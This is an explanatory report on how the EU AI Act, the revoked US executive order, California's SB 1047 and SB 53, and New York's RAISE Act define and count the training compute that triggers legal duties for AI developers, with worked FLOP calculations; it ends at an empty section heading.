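# How AI laws define the training compute that triggers obligations

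## What is training compute, and why do laws use it as a trigger?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023 the European Union, California, New York and, for a time, the US federal government have used that total as a legal trigger. Once a model's training passes a set number of operations, called a compute threshold, its developer takes on duties such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety plan. A threshold is not a cap, because a developer that meets these duties may exceed it by any amount.

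The thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and which operations count toward the total also varies by law. The second difference is harder for outsiders to see because it depends on how developers make a model and at which stages the computation happens.

### Operations, totals and speeds

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. If the numbers are in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation, the step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Chips can also do AI arithmetic on whole numbers, so the American texts count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mentions only floating-point operations. The totals are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

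Chip makers instead advertise speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s). Multiplying that speed by running time gives the total number of operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 chips. In practice it would take more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The European Commission (2025), in its non-binding guidelines on general-purpose AI models, assumes in its worked examples that chips reach half their rated speed, which would double the number of chips needed.

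The abbreviations are easy to confuse. "FLOPS" usually means operations per second, but many writers use it, or "FLOPs", as a plural for a total. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set one of its thresholds at a total of three times 10^25 operations, which a commentary on the legal blog Inside Global Tech gave as "FLOPS". As a speed, that would be absurdly high, 300,000 times the 10^20 operations per second that the same bill set as the minimum for a "computing cluster", according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

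Some legal texts use both total operations and operations per second, which probably contributes to the confusion between them. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, in the next line, on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). A cluster running continuously at 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

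### Where the operations go

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass). The training software then works backwards through the model, calculates how each parameter contributed to the prediction's error, and adjusts the parameters (the backward pass).

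The cost of this is easy to estimate. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P parameters spends about 2P operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, 4P. Training on D tokens therefore takes

C ≈ 6 × P × D

operations. The European Commission gives this formula for large "dense" language models, in which every parameter works on every token. It leaves out the extra work that long inputs cause, which is small in large models. One of the Commission's own examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

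6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 130 times too little to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, and 1,300 times too little for the American 10^26.

Generating text needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2P operations per token, a third of what training on a token takes. The model above therefore uses about 7.6 billion operations for each token it generates, and generating a trillion tokens would use about a tenth of its training compute. Much of modern training involves models generating text, so lawmakers defining training compute have to decide whether to count that generation as training.

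Pre-training is the first stage and has traditionally been the biggest. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and the formula 6PD gives the compute directly. Some of that text may be synthetic data, generated by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Generating this data takes 2P operations per token, and training on it takes another 6P per token. P differs between the two models, and the one generating the data is often larger. Developers also filter synthetic data, so a developer that keeps one sample in ten has still used compute to generate all ten.

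Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as examples of helpful answers. It uses the same arithmetic per token as pre-training, but far fewer tokens. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually uses around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that the highest figure they knew of for a general-purpose model was 14%.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The model attempts a task, such as a maths problem, many times over. Each attempt is a rollout. A checking program or a second model scores the rollouts, and the training software then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A rollout token that the model generates and then learns from once costs about 8P: 2P to write it and 6P to learn from it. A rollout that the developer throws away costs 2P per token and leaves no mark on the parameters. So a definition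 that covered only the parameter updates would miss a quarter of this work even if the developer used every rollout, and more if it discarded many. (A second model that does the scoring adds operations of its own.)

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Training the student takes the ordinary 6PD operations, usually with a small P. Generating the teacher's outputs adds 2P operations per token, where P is the teacher's larger parameter count. Training the teacher also took compute, which can far exceed everything else, and someone may have done that training years earlier for other reasons. Merging is the extreme case, in which a developer combines the parameters of two or more trained models, for example by averaging them. Averaging takes almost no compute, so practically all the operations behind a merged model went into training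 the original models.

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that laws should count only pre-training compute. Researchers had measured the link between compute and performance using pre-training compute, they wrote, so a threshold on the cumulative total had no empirical basis. They added that fine-tuning used too little compute to change the total much, and that recalculating the total each time somebody fine-tuned a model would be impractical. They conceded that the stages after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. But adding 1% to the total for those stages would barely reflect a gain of that size, so the advice was reasonable for the models of 2024.

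It quickly became outdated. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's research service with the same title and Heim as a co-author, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, with exclusions only on stated criteria. To illustrate the change, they cited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that used roughly 20% of its compute after pre-training. They said they would likely have made different recommendations a year earlier, and that DeepSeek was the only developer of such reasoning models to have published details of how it divided its compute. There is also no standard method for measuring the total, so each legislature has had to decide for itself what to count.

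### Why legislators chose compute

The main advantage of training compute as a trigger is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, using the number of parameters and tokens it has chosen and the chips it has booked. Capability tests require a trained model, and users can be counted only after release. Heim and Koessler rule out both measures as a first filter for this reason, although they regard capability tests as the better guide to risk.

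California's legislators gave weight to this kind of convenience in SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Few measures other than compute would do well on all three criteria.

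Training compute also rises with cost, because more operations require more chips and electricity. A high threshold therefore leaves out nearly everyone who cannot pay for them, including most universities and start-ups. The findings at the start of SB 53 refer to following the frontier of AI research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". SB 1047 included cost directly in its definition, which required a model to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

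Training compute is useful as a trigger only if it is related to what a model can do. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as its training compute grows. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models by the research institute Epoch AI, in which larger training runs are associated with lower error. Models with lower error tend to have broader abilities. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and its failures affect more people because more people come to rely on it. The link between compute and ability is weaker for any single task, since the training technique can matter more than the amount of compute.

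The AI Act makes this inference a legal presumption. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the current text on the Commission's website, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is "presumed to have high impact capabilities", and the Act classifies models with such capabilities as having systemic risk. The correlation is imperfect. One reason Newsom (2024) gave for his veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message* was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Heim and Koessler would accept this point. They defend using a threshold to pick out models for a closer look, then evaluating those models to decide which safeguards they need.

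### The instruments and their status

Only the EU's and California's thresholds bind developers today. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the federal executive order as revoked, and SB 1047 never became law. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026, but its duties don't begin until 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act's definition of a frontier model repeats California's almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

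The Commission's guidelines are not binding. They explain how the Commission reads the AI Act, including how it expects developers to add up their compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, dates the final text to 18 July 2025 and says it is likely to change as the technology does.

| Instrument | Date | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | What exceeding it triggers |
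|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety-test results |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force August 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
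| European Commission guidelines | July 2025 | Published, not binding | Explain how to count towards the Act's 10^25 | No duties of their own |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never became law | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; for fine-tuning a covered model, at least 3 × 10^25 and more than $10 million | Would have required a safety protocol, the ability to shut the model down, and yearly audits |
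| California SB 53 | Enacted 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million in annual revenue, also a published safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Amendments signed 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports; above $500 million in annual revenue, also a disclosure statement filed with the state |

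## How did the 2023 US executive order and California's vetoed SB 1047 count it?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which California and New York later used, but included almost nothing on how to count them. Over the next fifteen months, the Commerce Department wrote two definitions that were more detailed, neither of which is in force. Meanwhile, California's legislators added a cost threshold in SB 1047, along with a separate test for fine-tuning.

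### The executive order

In section 4.2 of the 2023 order, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Commerce was to write the technical test for which models had to be reported. Until it did, the default in the order's Federal Register text covered any model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

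The order defines an integer or floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving that type of number. Including assignments is odd, because they store values without calculating anything. The usual estimate of 6PD leaves them out, so a literal count would be higher than the one developers make.

For models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A model trained with 7.5 × 10^22 operations, as in the European Commission's worked example, would come close to it. The order doesn't define "primarily", which could refer to a share of the tokens or of the operations. It is also unclear how the lower threshold fits with the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, since a model specialised in proteins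 may have no broad training data and far fewer parameters. The default covers "any model" over the threshold, so the order was probably meant to include such models anyway.

The test for computing clusters did not depend on any model. An owner had to report machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Because the test used the theoretical maximum, a cluster counted even if it stood idle. Another provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies combined the two tests. By default, it covered a model only if the model needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of that kind. A developer who split the training between two smaller sites would have avoided the cloud provision, but the model would still have met the reporting test.

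The order has no rule for adding training runs together. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25. Under cumulative counting, which adds every stage into one total, the model reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the company must report. Under single-run counting, which compares each run with the threshold separately, neither run is large enough. The order's wording, "was trained using a quantity of computing power", fits cumulative counting slightly better because it describes the model's whole history, but it doesn't exclude single-run counting.

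Fine-tuning by a second company is even harder to count, because the order doesn't specify whether that company's total includes the operations the first one used, or which of the two should report. It also doesn't mention rollouts, synthetic data or distillation. In 2023 these omissions made little practical difference, because fine-tuning used so little compute that the choice of method mattered only for a model already very near the threshold.

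### Commerce's proposed reporting rule

Before it had a rule, Commerce sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security then proposed quarterly reporting in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the order's minimum was still above "all or virtually all models in use".

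The proposal applied the threshold to a training run instead of a model. A company would have had to notify the bureau if it was "conducting any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations", or planned to within six months. The bureau defined "training or training run" as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". It named techniques from both pre-training and fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training.

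Under that definition, fine-tuning is training. But on balance the text suggests that each run is counted separately, so fine-tuning compute would not be added to the pre-training total. The threshold applies to "any" run, and no clause combines one run with another. The duty also arises from conducting a run, or planning to, in a particular period. On this reading, the company in the example above, with runs of 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25, would have had nothing to report.

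A lawyer could reasonably argue the opposite, that pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are all one run, because the definition treats "training" and "training run" as the same thing and covers "any process" of learning from data. The bureau gave no rule for where a run ends. A developer that paused for a week, restarted from a saved copy with new data, or moved to different chips could not tell from the proposal whether it had begun a new run. A final rule would have needed to settle this, because the count depends on it.

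The bureau specified the arithmetic more exactly. Chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction, and a note to the proposal required developers to count this as two operations. A developer that counted instructions instead would halve its figure, reporting a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 8 × 10^25. Counting two operations matches the usual estimate of 2P operations per token for a forward pass.

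The bureau left biological models out of the proposal because it planned to survey them separately, using the order's threshold of 10^23. It also raised the network speed in the cluster test to 300 gigabits per second and removed the requirement that all the machines sit in a single data centre. The 10^20 figure was to be calculated "without sparsity", meaning without the higher speed that some chips reach when they can skip calculations involving zeros.

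President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before Commerce had made the rule final. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, shows that the rule was still a proposal in November 2024. The bureau had relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information on industries important to national defence. The revocation did not change the act, but it removed the instruction to use it for this purpose, and the proposed definition of a training run never took effect.

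### The export rule on model weights

In the same month, a week before the change of administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that explained in much more detail what to count. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of an unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. Commerce later rescinded the rule, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists it as defunct.

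This rule added together the operations used for pre-training "and any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning", but not those used to collect and curate data. The bureau gave the same formula for the basic calculation as the European Commission, six operations per parameter for each piece of training data.

The rule also counted some compute used to train or run other models, though no operation could count twice. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. If several unpublished generating models together exceeded the 10%, only the training of the one with the most operations counted.

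A made-up case shows how much this could matter. A developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 operations

A fifth of those tokens come from the developer's own larger model, which has 500 billion parameters and took 9.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Generating the 2 trillion tokens costs

2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 operations

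Adding all three amounts gives about 1.02 × 10^26. The small model passes the threshold, although its own training used less than 2% of that amount and the large model that taught it is below the threshold. If the developer had published the large model's weights, the total would have been 3.8 × 10^24. If only 9% of the tokens had come from the large model, the developer would have counted just the small model's own training.

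So the count jumped at 10%, and the rule could place a small student model under stricter control than its teacher. The rule did cover distillation, which the order and the proposed reporting rule did not address. It probably also covered rollouts, without naming them, because a model generates its own rollouts and the rule treated successive versions of a model as a single data-generating model. Once training on rollouts passed 10% of the total, the operations used to generate them would have counted. It is less clear whether this included rollouts the developer discarded, because the bureau excluded data curation.

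The control did not cover published models or models built from them with limited further training. The limit on that further training was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The preamble gives 2 × 10^25, apparently by mistake, since a quarter of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25. The rule also exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, so the effective threshold would have risen above 10^26 as published models improved.

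### SB 1047's two routes

SB 1047 reached the governor on 9 September 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), two days before Commerce published its proposed reporting rule. The bill applied to "covered models", and a model could become one in two ways. The first was training with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations at a cost above $100 million. Under the text in AGORA, the developer had to make its own reasonable assessment of this cost, using average cloud prices at the start of training. A company that owned its chips would thus use the rental price rather than its own expenses, and would exclude salaries. The $100 million threshold would have risen with inflation from 2026.

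The two conditions meet at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, because 10^26 operations then cost exactly $100 million. If p is the cloud price of one operation in dollars, the number of operations a model had to exceed was

the larger of 10^26 and 10^8 / p

Only the bill's compute figure mattered when computing cost more than a dollar per 10^18 operations. Below that price only the cost figure mattered, so further price drops would have raised the compute threshold without an amendment. At 50 cents, for instance, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered. An Nvidia A100 running at half its rated speed performs about 5.6 × 10^17 operations an hour, so renting one for about 56 cents an hour works out to a dollar per 10^18 operations.

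The second route was fine-tuning a model that was already covered, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A company that did this would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the full set of duties. The cost condition was easier to meet than on the first route. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so prices would have had to fall by two-thirds before the cost condition excluded any model that met the compute threshold.

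The bill did not add the two routes together. A company that fine-tuned a covered model twice, using 2 × 10^25 operations each time, would have stayed below the second threshold, because no clause required it to combine the two runs. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then trained with another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning might also have fallen outside both routes. The second route could not apply, because the bill defined fine-tuning as further training of a covered model or a copy of one, and the pre-trained model was not covered. The first route depended on whether "trained" included the reinforcement learning. The bill elsewhere called 10^26 the "initial compute threshold", which suggests that it did not. SB 53, which came later in California, expressly named training stages after pre-training.

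### How the fine-tuning rule changed

The fine-tuning route was a late addition. The 5 June draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced an earlier definition that had no cost test. The earlier definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Legislators gave up a test that would have caught more efficient models in exchange for a figure that developers could work out more easily.

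| Version of SB 1047 | What made a model "covered" | What happened to a fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or expected performance equal to a 2024 model of that size | Always a derivative of the original |
| 5 June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | No longer a derivative if fine-tuning used over 25% of the original's compute |
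| Committee version, 18 June 2024 | The same, or fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | A derivative if fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final text | The same, but the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | A derivative if fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million |

In the early drafts, the main duties fell on developers of models that were not derivatives, so someone who took a covered model and trained it further had none of these duties, however much compute they used. The 25% rule of 5 June took heavily modified models out of the derivative class, but it left unclear whether the original model's operations counted towards the modified model's 10^26 threshold. If they did not, a company could use 3 × 10^25 operations to train someone else's model further, and the result would be neither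 a derivative nor covered.

A fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations closed that gap. It appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is close to the earlier 25%. For one trained with 10^27, it is only 3%, so the fixed number would have covered more fine-tuners as the original models grew. The committee's version had no cost condition for fine-tuning. LegiScan lists four further amended drafts between 20 June and 22 August, and legislators added the $10 million condition in one of them.

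The final text defined a "covered model derivative" as an unmodified copy, a copy changed by means other than fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned with compute below the second threshold. It required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. The developer's duty to be able to shut models down applied only to copies it controlled.

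The $10 million condition seems to have left a gap in this definition. Legislators added it both to the fine-tuning route, where it spared small companies, and to the definition of a derivative. Read literally, the definition then covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. If someone spent a few thousand dollars on removing a model's safeguards, the resulting copy would have fallen outside the fine-tuning clause, although this is an obvious case for the original developer to plan for. A court might have avoided this result by treating the cost as part of the upper limit, or by relying on the bill's broader language about unsafe modifications. The committee's June wording did not have this problem because it covered every fine-tuned copy up to 3 × 10^25 operations.

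From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have set both compute figures by regulation and revised them every year. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations, and the original figures would have applied until the agency acted. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts. The committee's analysis described this as a protection for smaller companies, since only the legislature could alter the $100 million figure. The agency could have raised the compute figure freely, but lowering it would have had no effect on models that cost less than $100 million to train.

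### The veto and the reply

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

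Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. Legal Dive quoted his complaint that companies building a powerful technology would now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". In both statements he argued for having some law, but he did not answer Newsom's point about small models. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), he had earlier defended the thresholds by saying that they applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, and so would exempt most smaller start-ups. This explains why the bill left small models out, but it isn't evidence that they are safe.

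Newsom's point about small models was a fair criticism of the final text, but it was not an objection to compute thresholds in general. The executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower for one kind of specialised model, biological models, and SB 1047 had no equivalent. The performance test that legislators dropped in June would also have caught some smaller models. His complaint about basic functions is weaker, given the bill's purpose. Its duties began before training, when a developer may not know who will use the model or how, and several of the harms it addressed, such as the theft of a model's weights, can occur even if the developer's own customers use the model for mundane tasks.

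## What counts under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act?

A year after the veto of SB 1047, California enacted SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the cost test. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York copied SB 53's definitions into the amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws have one compute test for the model and another for its developer, and a model can meet the first even if no developer meets the second.

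### The count for a model

Both laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total must include compute for the original training run and for later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". This wording appears in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and in the amended New York text published by the New York State Senate (2026).

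The definition makes the compute count cumulative. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, reads both laws this way, as do Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, for California. The definition also closes a gap in SB 1047, because the earlier model can be any foundation model, including one below the threshold. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is a frontier model under both laws but might have escaped SB 1047.

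A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences therefore falls outside both laws, however large it is. The revoked federal order had a separate, lower threshold for such models.

The effect of the word "material" is less clear. The phrase "other material modifications" suggests that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are material, so even a small amount of either would count. A developer could argue that a trivial fine-tune is not a material modification and can be left out. The difference would matter only for a model very close to the threshold.

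The words "the developer" matter more, because they mean that only the developer's later modifications count toward the total. Summaries of the law sometimes omit them. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the total includes later modifications "applied to the model", without specifying by whom. Under that wording, a company's published model, trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, could cross the threshold because other people had fine-tuned their own copies. Neither law defines "developer" on its own, but the natural reading is the person whose model is being classified.

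### The developer's own compute

A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power in training to meet the 10^26 specification. The definition therefore covers developers whose training runs are unfinished.

Without the further condition, anyone who did even a little training on a frontier model would be a frontier developer. Courts generally try to give every clause some effect, and this one most naturally requires the person's own compute to exceed 10^26 operations.

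The condition probably counts only the compute a company has used itself, although this is an inference. It depends on what "the person has used", and a company that downloads finished weights has not used the compute that produced them. A lawyer could still argue that a company modifying someone else's model must count the original training run as its own, because the condition refers to the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and these include the rule that the original run counts.

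### Three cases

The simplest case is a company extending its own earlier model. Suppose it pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning a few months later, and then adds another 2 × 10^25 to make the next version. Under the text, the full 1.1 × 10^26 clearly counts because the company used all of it, even though each stage was below the threshold and the versions had different names.

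Now suppose the company applies the two additions to separate copies of the original. Each copy has taken 9 × 10^25 operations in total, so probably neither is a frontier model, because the definition covers the compute used to train a particular model, not a family of models. If the company then merges the copies by averaging their parameters, all 1.1 × 10^26 operations have contributed to the result. Counting them all seems right, but neither law mentions merging. A new model trained from random starting parameters would start at zero, since it isn't a modification of an earlier model.

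In the second case, a start-up downloads another firm's open-weight model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it with 10^24. The result is a frontier model, because the original run used twice the threshold. Whether the start-up is a frontier developer depends on the inference above. It isn't one on the own-compute reading, because it has used only 1% of the threshold.

Law firms' advice tends to support that reading but doesn't settle the question. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) treats companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models as outside the New York law. It advises organisations to check whether their own training exceeds the threshold, but doesn't specifically discuss fine-tuning. Cooley is more cautious, advising companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier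 models to check whether the New York law covers them. The findings in SB 53 support the narrower reading. They acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", which suggests legislators knew they were leaving such companies out.

The answer matters little for a start-up, because a developer with modest revenue has few duties under either law. It could matter a great deal for a bank with billions in revenue that fine-tuned the same model. If the original training run counted as the bank's own, the bank would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a safety framework. In New York, it would also have to file ownership details with the state and help pay for the office that enforces the law. It seems very unlikely that either legislature intended this, which is another reason to prefer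 the own-compute reading.

The original developer remains a frontier developer after others modify its model. But according to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, Governor Kathy Hochul noted in her memo approving the RAISE Act that large developers may describe the limits of what they know about safety incidents involving models that unaffiliated third parties have modified.

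The third case has two firms, each supplying 6 × 10^25 operations towards a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The model passes the threshold, but the developers' position depends on how they divide the work:

- If the first firm trains a model and sells it to the second, which continues the training, neither firm has used 10^26 operations. On the own-compute reading, this is a frontier model without a frontier developer, and nobody owes a report on it.
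- If the firms set up a company to do the training, that company has used the full amount and is a frontier developer in both states.
- If they train the model together without setting up a company, New York's definition of "person" probably covers them, because it includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 does not define "person", so a California court would have to decide whether each partner had used the whole run's compute or only half. The text doesn't resolve this.
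- If both firms merely rent chips to a third company, the third company is the one that trained the model and used the compute.

### The revenue test and affiliates

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. A frontier developer with no sales would be large if a retailer with $2 billion in revenue owned it. A minority investor's revenue would not normally count, though neither law defines "control".

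California's legislators originally set this threshold at $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they raised it to $500 million as one of several concessions to opponents, and gave developers below it a less demanding transparency report. That report covers basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties in New York's text apply only to large frontier developers, and Gluck describes California's the same way, so a smaller developer faces no fine under those provisions for breaching its duties.

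The compute test covers what "the person" has used and does not mention affiliates, while the revenue test, two definitions later, covers a developer "together with its affiliates". When legislators include a phrase in one definition and omit it from a neighbouring one, courts usually assume the omission was deliberate. On a literal reading, two subsidiaries that each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model would both be below the threshold, even though the law would combine their revenue.

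This probably wouldn't work in New York, where sister companies cooperating on a model look very much like a group acting in concert. California's text doesn't settle the question, but a court might reach the same result by treating the parent as the person that used all the compute, particularly if the parent planned and paid for both stages. That would be easier to justify for a closely managed group than for companies that share an owner but make their own decisions.

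### What neither law mentions

Several kinds of computing appear in neither definition, although developers have to decide whether to include them. The wording offers some clues. The total "shall include" the listed stages, which sets a minimum and does not expressly exclude anything else. It also covers "computing for" those stages, a broader phrase than computing that changes a model's parameters. The following are inferences from that wording:

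- **Rollouts** probably count, including those the developer discards, because reinforcement learning cannot happen without generating attempts to score.
- **Reward models**, which score those attempts, are harder to classify. Running one during reinforcement learning is probably computing for that stage. Training it beforehand produces a separate model, so a developer could reasonably leave that compute out.
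- **Synthetic data** probably doesn't count when a developer generates it before the original run, since making a training set is not the same as training on it. The phrase "computing for" leaves some room to argue otherwise.
- **Distillation** appears to count only the student's own training. The student is a new model, not a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's training run is not part of its history.
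- **Failed runs** depend on what the developer keeps. If a fault forces it to return to a saved copy and repeat a day's work, the lost day was still computing for the run. An abandoned run whose parameters nobody reuses was not part of training the final model.
- **Numerical precision** makes no difference to the count. An operation on 4-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although it is much cheaper to perform.

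Whether a law applies could depend on whether rollouts count as training compute. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 9 × 10^24 on the parameter updates in reinforcement learning. It discards half its rollouts, so generating all of them takes another 6 × 10^24. Counting the rollouts raises the model's total from 9.9 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26, which is enough to make it a frontier model.

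Neither law includes the Commerce Department's proposed rule that a combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations, but counting it as two is the usual convention, and a developer would have trouble defending any other.

New York may be able to answer some of these questions first. Its new office within the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, so it could probably issue instructions on counting rollouts but not replace the threshold. California's agencies have no comparable general power, and the state's yearly review of the definitions can only produce recommendations to the legislature.

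### New York's two versions

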